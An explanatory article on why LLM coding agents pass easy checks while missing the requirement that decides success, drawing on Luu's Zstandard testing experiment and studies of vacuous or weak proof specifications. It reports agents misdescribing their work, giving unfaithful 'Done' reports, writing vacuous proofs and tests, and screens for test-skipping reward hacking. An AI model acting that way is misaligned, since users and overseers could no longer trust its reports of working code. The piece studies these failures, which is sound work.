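# Why LLM coding agents satisfy the easily verifiable part of a task while losing the constraint that determines success

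## What does it mean to do the checkable part of a task and miss its point?

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it declares a task finished. Such agents sometimes do the part of a task that is easy to verify but miss the requirement that the task depended on. For example, in September 2026 the software engineer Dan Luu described agents that had to write and fuzz a decompressor for Zstandard, a common compression format. Fuzzing a program means running it on many generated inputs to find ones that make it fail. The agents relied heavily on random bytes, most of which the decompressor rejected as invalid, so the fuzzing repeatedly ran the same rejection code and hardly tested the decompression code.

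The file format makes this outcome almost certain. *RFC 8878* (Collet and Kucherawy), the public description of Zstandard, requires every frame of compressed data to start with the same four-byte number. Four random bytes match it about once in 4.3 billion tries (2³²), so a fuzzer testing a million random inputs a second would take more than an hour on average to find a match. The bytes that follow must also meet certain rules. For example, one bit of the header must be zero, and one of the four possible block types is always an error.

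The Fuzzing Book's chapter *Mutation-Based Fuzzing* describes this problem in a program that accepts web addresses, where random printable characters would produce the required opening about once in 74 trillion attempts. The chapter instead starts from a valid address and makes small random changes to it, which leaves many of the inputs valid. Zstandard is stricter, and small changes often break the file too, so a tester would more likely write a generator that builds well-formed frames with random contents. Random bytes can test whether the decompressor rejects invalid input without crashing, but they barely test whether it decompresses correctly.

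### How an agent comes to stop

The model only takes in text and produces text. The harness is the software around it that gives it tools, instructions and a record of its work. In *How coding agents work*, Willison reduces the design to a model, a system prompt (standing instructions that the user does not normally see) and tools in a loop, and thinks a few dozen lines of code are enough for a simple version.

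*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model the user's request with the instructions and a list of tools. If the model asks for a tool call, such as a command that runs the tests, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the record and sends the record back to the model. If the model instead writes a message to the user, the turn ends. Bolin's example of a closing message is "I added the architecture.md you asked for".

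The agent is finished when the model writes a message instead of another tool call. The basic loop has no separate step that compares the work with the request, so the model has to judge from the record whether the work meets it. If the agent ran a test, the record includes the result. If nobody wrote a test for a requirement, the record has no such result, whether or not the code meets the requirement. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build features that change over several stages, found that agents stop when their own tests pass. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) uses the label "green, then claimed" for this kind of ending, in which the agent ran tests, the last run passed, and the closing message claimed success.

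### Checks and the requirements behind them

A check is anything that gives a pass-or-fail result with little effort, such as a test, a verifier's exit code (the number a program returns to signal success or failure) or the fact that the agent ran a tool. The deciding constraint is the requirement that, if violated, makes the result a failure whatever else the agent did. Proxy satisfaction means passing a check that stands in for a requirement without meeting the requirement itself. In the Zstandard case, the check is that a fuzzer ran and nothing crashed. The deciding constraint on the fuzzing is that its inputs reach the decoding code, where the errors worth finding are. Random bytes pass the check without reaching that code.

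Different kinds of software test leave different gaps. A unit test runs a piece of code on one chosen input and compares the output with an expected answer. According to teaching notes from the University of Toronto, any one such test is usually easy to write, and choosing the cases is the hard part. Luu graded the decompressors with hidden tests, which are tests whose source the agent cannot read.

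Property-based testing replaces the single expected answer with a rule that the code must obey, and checks the rule on many generated inputs. The introductory example for Hypothesis, a Python library for this, checks that a sorting function's output contains the same set of values as its input and that no value is larger than the one after it. These two rules don't fully capture what sorting requires, because a set ignores repeats. A faulty function that turned 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 would pass both. Hillel Wayne writes on the Hypothesis site that the two hard parts of the technique are choosing good properties and generating complex inputs.

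Mutation testing evaluates a program's tests by deliberately inserting faults into the code and checking whether the tests fail. The Fuzzing Book's *Mutation Analysis* motivates this method with a weakness of coverage, the usual measure of how much of a program the tests execute. Tests can have high coverage without checking that any result is correct.

Formal verification checks code by mathematical proof instead of trial inputs. The specification, which states what the code must do, is written as a formula, and a tool checks a proof that the code satisfies it. Dafny is a programming language built for this purpose, and its *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) explains that a proof covers all possible cases, while tests cover only the ones they run. But a proof is only as useful as its formula. If a decompressor's specification required only that it never read past the end of its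 input, a program that returned an empty file for every input would satisfy it. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expects AI to take over writing proofs, since the proof checker will reject any invalid one, and expects the difficulty to move to defining the specification correctly.

At the extreme, a proof or test can be vacuous, meaning it would still pass if the code were wrong or absent. A test that asserts that true equals true is vacuous. So are proofs of the form "A implies A", which Luu found agents writing when they had a verification tool.

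### What unchecked requirements do to the odds

A few unchecked requirements can sink a task whose checks nearly always pass. Take an invented task with fifteen requirements. Ten have checks, and the agent meets each of those with probability 0.99. The other five have no checks, and the agent meets each with probability 0.9. If the requirements are independent, so that meeting one makes meeting another neither more nor less likely, the probabilities multiply:

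- All ten checks pass: 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904
- All five unchecked requirements hold: 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.590
- The whole task succeeds: 0.904 × 0.590 ≈ 0.534

The user sees every check pass in about 90% of runs and gets what they asked for in about 53%. In 37% of runs, every check passes but the work still fails. Meeting the ten checked requirements every time would increase the success rate only to 59%. Raising the chance of meeting each of the five unchecked requirements to 0.99 would increase it to 86%.

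The 53% assumes that failures are independent, but an agent that misreads a request may miss several requirements at once, which concentrates the failures in fewer runs. With the same fifteen probabilities, the success rate could range from 40%, if no two failures ever occur in the same run, to 90%, if they overlap as much as possible. Vasileva measured this overlap outside programming in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*. When models wrote text under several constraints, failures were close to independent, with an average correlation of 0.017 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always coincide. When models had to select items from generated scenes, the correlation was 0.89. Code could resemble either, so the 53% is best read as an illustration of how quickly small unchecked risks add up.

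### Failures that look similar

Proxy satisfaction is different from plain inability. Suppose an agent tries to build well-formed Zstandard frames, never gets the compression tables right, and stops with its tests failing. This is inability, because the agent worked on the requirement and the failing tests show that it fell short. In proxy satisfaction, the checks pass, and much of the agent's effort went into something other than the requirement.

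Sometimes an agent misses a requirement because the request left it out. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an example from that benchmark, which asks models to fix reported problems in real software projects. The original programmers had fixed three separate problems in one function of SymPy, a mathematics library. The task description covered only one of them, but the tests covered all three. Models often fixed the described problem correctly but failed on the other two, which they could not have learned about from the description. OpenAI audited problems that models often failed and found flawed tests in at least 59.4% of them, enough to distort the count of agents' failures.

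It is sometimes hard to tell whether a request was ambiguous or the agent missed its purpose. "Fuzz the decompressor" doesn't specify which inputs to use, but anyone who asks for fuzzing wants to find bugs, which rules out a fuzzer whose inputs almost never reach the decoder.

Missing the point of a task is a different failure from falsely reporting that it is complete. An agent can miss the point of fuzzing and still truthfully report that it ran 100,000 random inputs and saw no crash. Jamie Brandon, a programmer, told Luu about agents that misdescribed their work. When asked for snapshot tests, which compare a program's output with a saved copy of the correct output, they said they were writing them and then wrote a unit test.

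Both failures can occur in one run. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". But the pull request (a proposed change awaiting review) that it had to update tracked a different branch in the contributor's own copy of the project, so the work had gone to the wrong place. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) separately records what an agent changed on disk and what it said. In its small coding scenarios, agents rarely took a shortcut and then reported the job as done.

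Reward hacking is exploiting a flaw in the scoring to get credit without doing the task. For example, an agent might mark a failing test to be skipped so that the test run reports no failures. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a study of four coding agents, screened for such tampering and found no added skip markers in 504 steps of work. Agents did remove 101 assertion lines, which compare a test's result with the expected one, but removing an assertion can be ordinary maintenance as well as cheating. The random-bytes fuzzer was not reward hacking, because Luu graded the decompressor with tests hidden from the agents, and poor fuzzing earned them no points.

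### Two explanations

In September 2026 a Hacker News commenter discussing Luu's results contrasted two explanations for why an agent would settle for random bytes. One is that the agent does not know the technique. It may have learned what a fuzz test looks like without learning how a good tester chooses inputs. The other, which the commenter leaned towards, is that the agent does not keep its actual goal as the main constraint on what it does. On this view, it may know what fuzzing is for but fail to use that knowledge when making choices. The commenter was guessing and gave no measurements.

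The explanations lead to different predictions. If the agent lacks knowledge, it should answer badly when asked how to fuzz a Zstandard decompressor well. Better instructions should then fix much of the problem, perhaps as a skill, which is a file of instructions that an agent can open when it judges it relevant. If the goal has too little influence on what the agent does, the agent should answer well but still write the random-bytes fuzzer.

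The second explanation covers more than one kind of behaviour. In a recall-compliance gap, a model can restate a constraint but does not obey it. In specification satisficing, the agent considers an option that meets the requirement but settles for one that does not, for a reason it finds acceptable, such as that a generator of valid frames would take too long to write. Both explanations can apply at once. An agent could know fuzzing only roughly and ignore even what it does know once the first run finishes without a crash.

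## What do agents do when told to use a testing technique?

The random-bytes fuzzers came from an experiment in which Luu told agents to use a specific testing technique or tool, ranging from ordinary unit tests to theorem provers. Luu checked whether the resulting program was correct, then looked at how the agents had used the technique. In most runs the agents used it superficially, if at all, and relied on ordinary unit tests to get the program right.

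### The task and the instructions

Luu first built the task to compare programming languages. The agents worked in a container without internet access and had to write a complete Zstandard decoder from the format description and its published corrections. The hidden tests cover cases that a careful reader can derive from the description. The language comparison used 34 tests, the largest of which required decoding 4 GiB of data. Luu removed another test, which only about a tenth of agents passed, because the official zstd program also failed it and the description seemed ambiguous on that point.

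For the testing experiment, Luu kept the task and had every agent write in Rust. The agent was Codex running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at two effort settings, medium and xhigh, which control how much work the model puts into a task. One condition was the plain request with nothing added. Each of the other 25 added a short instruction, such as "Use QuickCheck" or "Use test-driven development". Every condition ran 80 times at each setting, which makes 160 runs per condition and 4,160 in all, not counting four further conditions that gave the agents a skill. The 26 conditions fall into six groups:

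| Group | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Tools for proofs and formal models | ACL2, Alloy, Creusot, Kani, Lean 4, SMT solvers, Spin, TLA+, Verus |
| Generated inputs | Fuzzing, property-based testing, and the libraries Hegel, Proptest and QuickCheck |
| Other techniques | Differential testing, metamorphic testing, mutation testing, test-driven development |
| Libraries for hand-written tests | Insta, rstest, Rust's built-in test framework |
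| Reviewing | Audit the code; audit and fuzz risky areas |
| General | Nothing added; "Make no mistakes"; use the best technique for the job |

The score was the share of runs in which the program passed every hidden test, so a decoder that was complete except for one wrong formula scored the same as a program that failed every test. Under this scoring, a technique helps only if the agent applies it to the parts of the format that agents tend to get wrong.

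### The scores

No instruction improved the score by much. The plain request scored well above average, ahead of 18 of the 25 instructions in Luu's ranking. Luu's explanation is that most instructions led agents to do useless work. "Make no mistakes", a joke entry, scored slightly higher than the plain request, but agents behaved the same way under both, and Luu attributes the difference to chance.

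Luu had written down some predictions beforehand, most with little confidence. Luu correctly predicted that test-driven development would do worse than average (55% confidence) and that formal tools would not do better than average (52%), but the reasoning behind the second prediction was wrong. Luu had expected formal tools and good tests to do about equally well on a simple problem if used with equal competence, but the agents used both badly.

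The order of the conditions is weak evidence about which technique is best, and Luu warns against drawing strong conclusions from it. If all 26 conditions had a true success rate of 50%, then with 160 runs each, a condition's measured rate would typically be off by about 4 percentage points, and the best and worst conditions would still be about 16 points apart. Some conditions also ranked differently at different effort settings, such as auditing, which had the best score at xhigh but a below-average one at medium. Luu's *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* reports similar noise in a task that asked agents to speed up some code. The standard deviation between runs of one model at one setting was 7.5 percentage points, more than the gap between the best and worst averages of all the OpenAI models and settings compared.

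What the agents did in those runs is more informative than the ranking.

### Inputs that never reached the decoding code

Agents told to fuzz tried random bytes and random changes to valid files, and most inputs of both kinds were rejected. A fuzzer that runs 100,000 inputs of random bytes has about a 1 in 43,000 chance of ever matching the four-byte number that opens a Zstandard frame. Collet and Kucherawy also define 16 other opening numbers for "skippable" frames, which hold a user's own data and which a decoder has to skip. A random input is therefore 16 times as likely to start a frame that the decoder ignores as one that it has to decode.

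Adding the right four bytes to the front of each random input would still leave most of them invalid. The header bit that must be zero rules out half of them, and the block type that is always an error rules out a quarter of the rest. A 21-bit field then gives the size of the block, which may not exceed 128 KB, and about one random value in sixteen is small enough. Together, these rules let through at most about one random frame in 43 (1/2 × 3/4 × 1/16). Compressed blocks have further rules. For example, a decoder must treat some of the compressed data as corrupt unless decoding uses every bit, so a small change to a valid file often ends in an error message.

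In 10 of the 160 fuzzing runs, the agent instead generated structured inputs, which follow the format but have random contents. Five of those runs found real bugs, some of them non-trivial, making this one of the more effective uses of a technique in the experiment. But ten runs are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and agents that thought of structured inputs may have been working more carefully in general.

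Results were similar for the property-based testing libraries. All 160 agents told to use QuickCheck did so, but 63 checked only one property. Most wrote simple smoke tests, which check little beyond whether the program runs, and fed them fully random inputs. Agents told to use Hegel usually wrote the decoder and tested it in the ordinary way before reading Hegel's documentation and adding one to four simple properties.

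Agents did somewhat better with Proptest, a third library of this kind. Most of the tests were uninteresting, but Proptest's shrinking sometimes helped. After a failure, shrinking looks for a simpler input that still fails, which makes the bug easier to find. When the instruction said only "property-based testing", every agent chose Proptest, so the experiment accidentally tested that condition twice. Both runs scored well above average, while QuickCheck, which supports the same technique, had the fifth-lowest score of the 26. Luu doesn't know why agents did better with Proptest.

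### Ordinary tests under another name

In response to several instructions, agents wrote the unit tests they would have written anyway. Agents told to use Rstest, a library for tests that share prepared data (fixtures), used it to write standard unit tests and ignored the fixtures. Agents told to use Insta, a library for snapshot tests, wrote hardly any snapshots. When told to choose suitable methods themselves, most agents wrote unit tests, a few did some limited fuzzing, and none used the other tools in the container.

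Agents told to use Rust's built-in framework wrote twice as many unit tests as usual at medium effort and 25% more at xhigh, but their code was no more correct. When they got something wrong, they had often left the behaviour untested or written the wrong answer into the test. Yossi Kreinin, a programmer who commented on the results, thinks tests with fixed inputs and outputs encourage the second mistake, because it is easy to run the code, copy its output into the test as the expected answer, and decide it looks sensible. A tester who generates inputs has to write code that checks whether an output is right, and so has to think about what "right" means.

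Test-driven development (TDD) had a larger effect on how agents worked. In TDD, the programmer writes a small failing test, adds just enough code to make it pass, and repeats. Agents told to use TDD had at least one failing test before they wrote any substantial code in 67 of 160 runs, compared with none under the plain request. They also wrote about twice as many tests, including more of every broad type. But few worked in the small steps TDD calls for, and their programs were correct less often than average. TDD also did badly in a second task based on IMAP, an email protocol.

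TDD agents wrote more tests that touched Zstandard's four-stream feature than other agents did, yet they were more likely to fail the hidden test for it. The feature stores part of a block as four separately compressed streams. According to Collet and Kucherawy, a six-byte table gives the compressed sizes of the first three streams, and the decoder calculates the fourth by subtraction. Each of the first three holds a quarter of the data, rounded up, and the last holds the rest, so ten bytes split into three, three, three and one. One reason TDD agents missed bugs was that their tests tended to make all four streams identical. Such tests pass even if the decoder mixes up the order of the streams, and they never include a shorter last stream.

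The agents told to use the proof tool Verus had the same problem. They tested the four-stream feature in 89 of 160 runs, the same number as with the plain request, but their tests were more likely to use identical streams or to expect a wrong result. Using Verus shouldn't make a programmer's unit tests worse, and Luu says this may be a coincidence. Kreinin suggests that TDD has this problem because someone who writes the tests before the code knows less about which cases will be hard.

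Willison (2026), by contrast, recommends the instruction "Use red/green TDD" (red for a failing test, green for a passing one) as a short way to get better results from coding agents. Luu's result is evidence against relying on that instruction for a task like this one. It is weaker evidence about TDD itself, because the agents rarely did it. The instruction could still help with the everyday features that most programmers ask for.

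Three other techniques lost their purpose in different ways:

- **Differential testing** runs the same inputs through two or more implementations and looks for differences. In 135 of 160 runs the agents did something that could count as this, but none wrote two full implementations. Where a comparison might have caught a bug, they wrote the same code twice with the same bug in it, so the two versions agreed.
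- **Metamorphic testing** checks that related inputs give outputs with the right relationship. Agents chose some sensible rules, for example that inserting a skippable frame between two other frames must not change the output. But these rules didn't touch the parts that agents often got wrong.
- **Mutation testing** rarely happened. Agents mostly wrote normal tests and altered a few things by hand.

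Readers on Hacker News questioned the mutation testing result. One asked why the agents hadn't used a tool that inserts faults automatically, with a rule that fails the build if the tests miss too many of them. An agent can't ignore a failed build the way it might ignore an instruction. Another reader described such a rule catching a test that had looked fine but passed on both the correct and the altered code. A third defended having the model insert faults itself, because it can write realistic bugs, while automated tools mostly swap operators. Enforced mutation testing could well work better than what the agents did, but Luu's experiment measured what agents do when a user simply asks for the technique by name.

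### Proofs and models beside the code

Nine conditions named tools for formal proofs or models. Verus and Creusot can prove that Rust code meets a specification. Lean 4 and ACL2 are theorem provers. Alloy, Spin and TLA+ check a simplified model of a system, while Kani checks the Rust code itself. An SMT solver determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic formulas all at once.

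Agents using Verus never applied it to the decoder. They proved a few abstract facts related to Zstandard, for example that an operation stays within bounds if it starts from a valid position. This was reasonable to prove, but the bugs were elsewhere. Many proofs were also vacuous. One assumed that three numbers were each above zero and no larger than the window (the earlier data that a decoder can copy from), then concluded the same thing with the numbers listed in a different order. Agents using Lean mostly proved facts about arithmetic that also didn't cover the error-prone areas. Lean had the fourth-lowest score, although Luu had expected it to do relatively well because it is fashionable and AI companies might have trained models on it.

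The modelling tools had little influence on the program. With TLA+, 159 of 160 agents built a model, usually after they had written much of the code and many of the ordinary tests. Many of the bugs were in the entropy coding, the part of the format that gives common symbols shorter codes, but only 30 agents modelled it. Agents sometimes found and fixed errors in their models, but Luu found no case where this led to a change in the Rust code. With Spin, agents that modelled a class of behaviour were no more likely to pass the hidden tests for it. One Alloy model led to a code change. The model contained an 8-bit number that overflowed, so the agent added a safeguard to the program. The program used 64-bit numbers, which could never overflow with those inputs, so the safeguard only made the code more complicated.

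Kani did better in that some agents ran it on the actual decoder. In one run out of 160, it caught a non-trivial bug, which the agent fixed. Agents told to use ACL2 scored higher than those given the plain request, but Luu excluded the many ACL2 runs that exceeded a 192 GiB memory limit, which biases the result in an unknown direction.

The SMT solver condition produced the clearest example of a proof that had no effect on the code. A Zstandard block contains a list of copying instructions called sequences. When there are 32,512 or more, Collet and Kucherawy give their number as

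`byte1 + (byte2 << 8) + 0x7F00`

where `byte2 << 8` is byte2 multiplied by 256 and `0x7F00` is 32,512 in hexadecimal. Many agents wrote `| 0x7F00` instead of `+ 0x7F00`. The `|` operator, called bitwise OR, compares two numbers in binary and puts a 1 wherever either of them has a 1. It gives the same result as addition only if the two numbers never have a 1 in the same position. With byte1 set to 5, the two versions give:

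| byte2 | Correct (addition) | Faulty (bitwise OR) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32,517 | 32,517 | 0 |
| 1 | 32,773 | 32,517 | 256 |
| 2 | 33,029 | 32,517 | 512 |

The faulty version gives the same answer for every value of byte2 below 128 as it does for 0, so a test in which byte2 is 0 passes with either version. Only a block with at least 32,768 sequences can expose the bug. A block can hold at most 131,072 bytes of decompressed data, so its sequences would have to average four bytes or fewer. An ordinary test file is unlikely to contain such a block, and a tester would probably have to build one on purpose.

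Agents used the solver to prove properties related to this calculation and then wrote the wrong version in Rust. The solver checks only the formulas that the agent enters, so a proof about the correct formula doesn't rule out a mistake in the code. The solver could have immediately found two bytes on which the two versions differ, but the agent would have had to suspect the mistake to run that query.

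### Agents found the risky parts and tested them badly

Agents were fairly good at predicting where bugs would be. When told to audit and fuzz risky areas, agents at medium effort mostly ignored the instruction, but agents at xhigh effort concentrated on entropy coding, the code that reads individual bits, and the decoder's internal state, where agents often missed bugs. However, the inputs they generated were often random and mostly invalid. In many cases they also checked only for crashes, so a decoder that returned the wrong data without crashing would pass.

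Agents told simply to audit their code did so in 152 of 160 runs, and in 151 of those they claimed to have found an issue and changed the code. They usually chose reasonable areas to check, but most audited in the same session in which they had written the code, and they often repeated their original mistake. In 42 runs the agent handed the audit to a separate agent, and these runs scored worse. This may only be because agents asked for help when the work was already going badly.

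The reversed bitstream shows how an agent can identify a risk and still fail to test for it. In Zstandard, the compressor writes bits forwards and the decompressor reads them backwards, starting from the end. Collet and Kucherawy explain that the compressor therefore has to encode the last item first. Take a simplified code in which the letter a is 0 and b is 1:

- To store "aab", the compressor writes b, a, a, which is 100. A correct decoder reads this from the end and gets "aab". A faulty one reads from the start and gets "baa".
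- To store "aba", the compressor writes 010. Both decoders get "aba".

In one medium-effort run that used a short testing skill written by Luu, the agent identified the bitstream's reversed order as risky, worked out the correct behaviour independently, audited the code, and wrote a relevant test. But the test input was a palindrome, which reads the same in both directions, so the test passed even though the decoder was wrong. Other agents made the same mistake, and across that condition, naming the reversed bitstream as a risk didn't improve results on the hidden tests that exercised it.

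The fuzzing agents used random data as the compressed file, which the decoder rejects at once because random data has only about a one in 4.3 billion chance of matching the opening number of a frame. They could have used random data as the contents of a valid file instead. If an agent had put random text through a correct compressor and decoded the result, it would almost certainly have exposed the reversed order, because eight random bytes are equally unlikely to form a palindrome.

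Unfamiliarity with the format alone is unlikely to explain these failures. The agent in the palindrome run knew that the order mattered and what could go wrong, but it still didn't choose an input on which a right and a wrong decoder would give different answers.

### How far the results reach

The experiment used one model and one main task, and Luu discusses the IMAP task only briefly. Zstandard is unusual work for most programmers, with a thorough specification and a lot of bit manipulation, and the failures were often specific to Zstandard. Luu also found a peculiar failure in the language comparison, where 36 of 40 medium-effort decoders written in Clojure failed tests because agents misused a function that rejects byte values from 128 to 255. The same model may have different weaknesses on a web application or a database.

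Luu describes the post as a quick write-up of a half-baked result and leaves out most of the experimental details. Coding agents set up the tasks and introduced many faults in doing so. Luu estimates that the language comparison needed over 100 fixes, counting each affected language separately, and expects more faults remain. In the testing experiment, a couple of striking early results came from setup errors and disappeared after Luu fixed them.

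Judgements such as "superficial" also depend on who makes them. Luu relied on reading the results after trying models and finding their analysis full of basic reasoning errors. Luu also has strong views about testing, having spent the first decade of a career at a processor company that used almost no hand-written tests and no unit tests. Someone who thinks more highly of unit tests might have judged the agents less harshly. The counts depend less on the judge, since whether an agent built two implementations or checked a single property is mostly a matter of fact.

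Hacker News readers raised other objections. One argued that testing can't be separated from how the code is structured, and that most of the work of testing well is in getting that structure right. Another replied that the agent wrote both the code and the tests and knew the testing instruction from the start, so it could have structured the code to suit the tests. A third complained that without the exact prompts, nobody can reproduce the experiment or try another workflow on it.

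Another objection was that one short instruction for a complicated program isn't a good test of an agent's ability. It doesn't show what agents can do at their best, and Luu says that checking an agent's work and typing a few more sentences can often get good results quickly. But the experiment mainly shows what happens when a user has heard that a technique is useful, names it, and leaves the agent to work out the rest.

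### When a person supplies the direction

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment, but other reports describe agents that fuzzed more productively. Luu wrote in June 2026 that fuzzers written by language models found real and often serious bugs in most projects within minutes, even though they varied their inputs badly and missed basic cases. Existing software may be an easier target because it can contain years of undiscovered bugs, and many programs accept a far wider range of inputs than a Zstandard decoder does.

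*GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) describes how the security company Trail of Bits told a model to look for a specific class of dangerous bug in zlib, another compression library. Within a day, the model had built fuzzing programs for about a dozen of the library's entry points, along with starting inputs and special builds. Some of these builds used sanitizers, which detect errors such as invalid memory access while a program runs. The company estimates that this work would have taken a skilled researcher weeks, and several findings were going through disclosure at the time of writing. A model can therefore build a serious fuzzing setup for a compression format, but this one was made for security work and had a much narrower goal than Luu's agents. Sanitizers also report memory errors automatically, whereas a new decoder can return wrong data without raising an error.

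SemiAnalysis' *finding miscompiles for fun not profit* describes a fuzzer that did check outputs. An engineer and Codex wrote it together to test LLVM, a widely used compiler. It generated random programs, ran them through part of the compiler, and checked that each still did the same thing afterwards. The engineer found and fixed five bugs in a few weeks. The fuzzer used valid programs as inputs and compared results instead of waiting for a crash, both of which Luu's fuzzing agents usually failed to do. But the engineer helped design it, so we can't tell from this project whether Codex would have chosen the method alone.

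*Spec-Driven PBT* (2026) points out that existing methods for agent-written property-based tests take their properties from the code, including its comments and the places that call it, and proposes taking them from the specification alone. A property copied from faulty code can repeat the fault, as the two matching implementations did in the differential testing runs. *Spec-Driven PBT* also cites a 2025 study of 40 Python projects by Ravi and Coblenz, in which each property-based test caught about 50 times as many deliberately inserted faults as the average unit test. A weakness in the technique therefore probably doesn't explain why the QuickCheck agents found so little.

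## What does a proof accepted by a verifier show?

An accepted proof shows that the code meets the specification written for it. The verifier doesn't receive the user's request, so it can't check whether the specification matches that request. In Luu's Verus and Lean runs, the tools accepted proofs that had nothing to do with the decoder's bugs, because the proofs were valid.

### What the verifier checks

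In Dafny and Verus, a function's specification has two parts. The precondition, marked `requires`, states what must be true of the inputs. The postcondition, marked `ensures`, states what must be true of the result. The verifier tries to prove that every input that meets the precondition leads to a result that meets the postcondition.

Loops need extra help, because the verifier can't know in advance how many times a loop will run. The programmer supplies a loop invariant, which is a statement that stays true each time the loop repeats. Yan, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Re:Form*, give the example of a function that adds the whole numbers from 0 to n. Its precondition is that n is at least −1, and its postcondition is that the sum s equals n(n + 1)/2. A simple version starts with s and a counter i at 0. As long as i is at most n, it adds i to s and then increases i by 1. The invariants are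 that s = i(i − 1)/2 and that i is between 0 and n + 1. The proof then has three steps:

- Before the loop starts, s and i are both 0, which fits the formula. Since n is at least −1, i is also no larger than n + 1.
- If the formula holds before a repetition, adding i to s gives i(i + 1)/2. This is the same formula with i + 1 in place of i, so it still holds afterwards.
- The loop stops once i is greater than n. Since i is at most n + 1, it must equal n + 1, and the formula gives s = n(n + 1)/2, as the postcondition requires.

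Dafny turns such steps into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver. It also checks that the program terminates and never divides by zero or reads outside an array. If the solver fails to prove a formula, the code may be wrong, the invariant may be too weak, or the proof may be too hard for the solver to find.

### A function that always returns 0

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, use the example of a request to return the largest number in a list. Here is a wrong answer to that request in Dafny:

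```
method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  requires |nums| > 0
  ensures result >= 0
{
  result := 0;
}
```

For the list 5, 3, 7, this function returns 0 instead of 7. Dafny accepts it because 0 is not negative, which is all the postcondition requires. Without the `ensures` line, Dafny would have nothing to prove about the result and would accept the function too.

A better postcondition would require the result to be at least as large as every number in the list. This would rule out returning 0 but still allow a function that adds up the absolute values, which returns 15 for the same list. If the contract also requires the result to be in the list, only the right answer satisfies it.

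In *DafnyCert*, Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) call a specification strong if it allows exactly one result for each valid input, and weak if it allows more than one for some input. They tested 3,910 verified functions from two Dafny benchmarks and showed that 3,323 (85%) had weak specifications. One function, whose specification the benchmark had labelled strong, calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too high. Its postcondition requires only that the number not be negative. Silva and colleagues replaced the function with one that returns 0, and the replacement also verified. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original returns 462.

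A specification can be weak on purpose because some tasks have several right answers, such as any of the shortest routes between two places. People also leave gaps by accident. Silva and colleagues describe IronFleet, a distributed system verified in Dafny, whose specification didn't require each request to take effect exactly once. Researchers disabled the code that removes duplicate requests, and the system still passed verification.

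### Acceptance, binding and fidelity

Vempaty and colleagues separate three questions that the label "verified" conflates. Acceptance is whether the verifier accepts the proof. Binding is whether a postcondition refers to a definition in the separate specification file, such as a rule called `MaxCorrect` that defines what counts as the maximum. Fidelity is whether the specification captures what the user wanted. The function that returns 0 fails binding if it has no postcondition. If its postcondition refers to `MaxCorrect`, but `MaxCorrect` allows any non-negative number, the function passes binding but fails fidelity.

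To measure binding, they reproduced a system that Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula published in 2025, in which a model writes a program in Dafny and a tool translates it into Python. They used Claude Opus 4.7 as the model and made ten attempts at each problem in three Python benchmarks. HumanEval has 164 short problems, and the other two are generally harder:

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
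|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that Dafny accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Accepted programs with a postcondition bound to the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The low rates are weak evidence of how well the model can write specifications, because the prompt never asked for postconditions. Vempaty and colleagues copied the prompt's example from the original work. It showed a function without a postcondition, followed by some expected results, which Dafny assumes during verification and checks only when the program runs. The model may simply have followed this example. Vempaty and colleagues therefore criticise the practice of reporting acceptance alone, not the system.

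A missing reference to the specification also doesn't show that a proof is vacuous. A postcondition written directly into the contract, for example that the result is twice the input, can be complete on its own. A postcondition that does refer to a rule can still be vacuous if the rule is always true. The programs were mostly right, since 92.6% of the HumanEval attempts passed the benchmark's basic tests. The tests are the evidence for this, because most of the proofs covered only matters such as termination.

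Vempaty and colleagues then tested whether binding is enough, using their own system, which rejects unbound proofs and translates the verified programs into Rust. Hidden tests failed 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) on one benchmark and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) on another. Weak specifications could explain these failures, but so could the translation into Rust or faults in the tests, and the study doesn't separate these causes.

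On the second benchmark, they also checked the specifications of the 1,316 verified programs that passed the hidden tests. These checks included running each postcondition on right and wrong outputs to see whether it accepted the right ones and rejected the wrong ones. Only 535 programs (41%) passed these checks. In the other cases, the model had usually written a working program, but its contract didn't accurately describe the task.

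### Comparing contracts with a reference

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VerusEval*, asked models for contracts explicitly. They ran five models in four workflows on 762 tasks, which produced 13,716 files, each meant to contain Rust code, a contract and a proof. Verus accepted about half of them. Wang and colleagues put 7,081 accepted files through three checks:

- The triviality check tries to prove that no input can meet the precondition, or that every result meets the postcondition.
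- The input-output check tests whether the contract allows correct results and rejects wrong results and invalid inputs.
- The comparison check tries to prove that the contract is logically equivalent to a reference contract for the task.

Only 42.3% of the accepted files passed all three checks. The input-output check rejected 23.6%, and of the files that passed it, 63.2% had contracts provably equivalent to the reference. In one task, the function had to return a shortest list from a collection of lists. The generated contract required the result to have the right length but not to come from the collection. If the collection contains [1, 2] and [3], the contract allows [9].

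The share of contracts that are wrong is less certain. At least one check flagged 53.5% of the accepted files, but for more than half of those the only evidence was a failed attempt to prove equivalence, which may just mean the proof was too hard for the solver. About 24% of all accepted files had stronger evidence against them, either a specific case where the contract was wrong or a proof that the contract was trivial.

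Some of the references were also faulty. Wang and colleagues reviewed 61 that looked suspicious and found apparent defects in 36. The reference for finding the smallest number in an array didn't require the result to be in the array, the same omission that lets a sum of absolute values pass as a maximum. All 11 accepted contracts for this task, from five models, included the missing requirement, and the comparison check flagged all of them as different from the reference. After Wang and colleagues repaired the reference, 10 of the 11 were equivalent to it.

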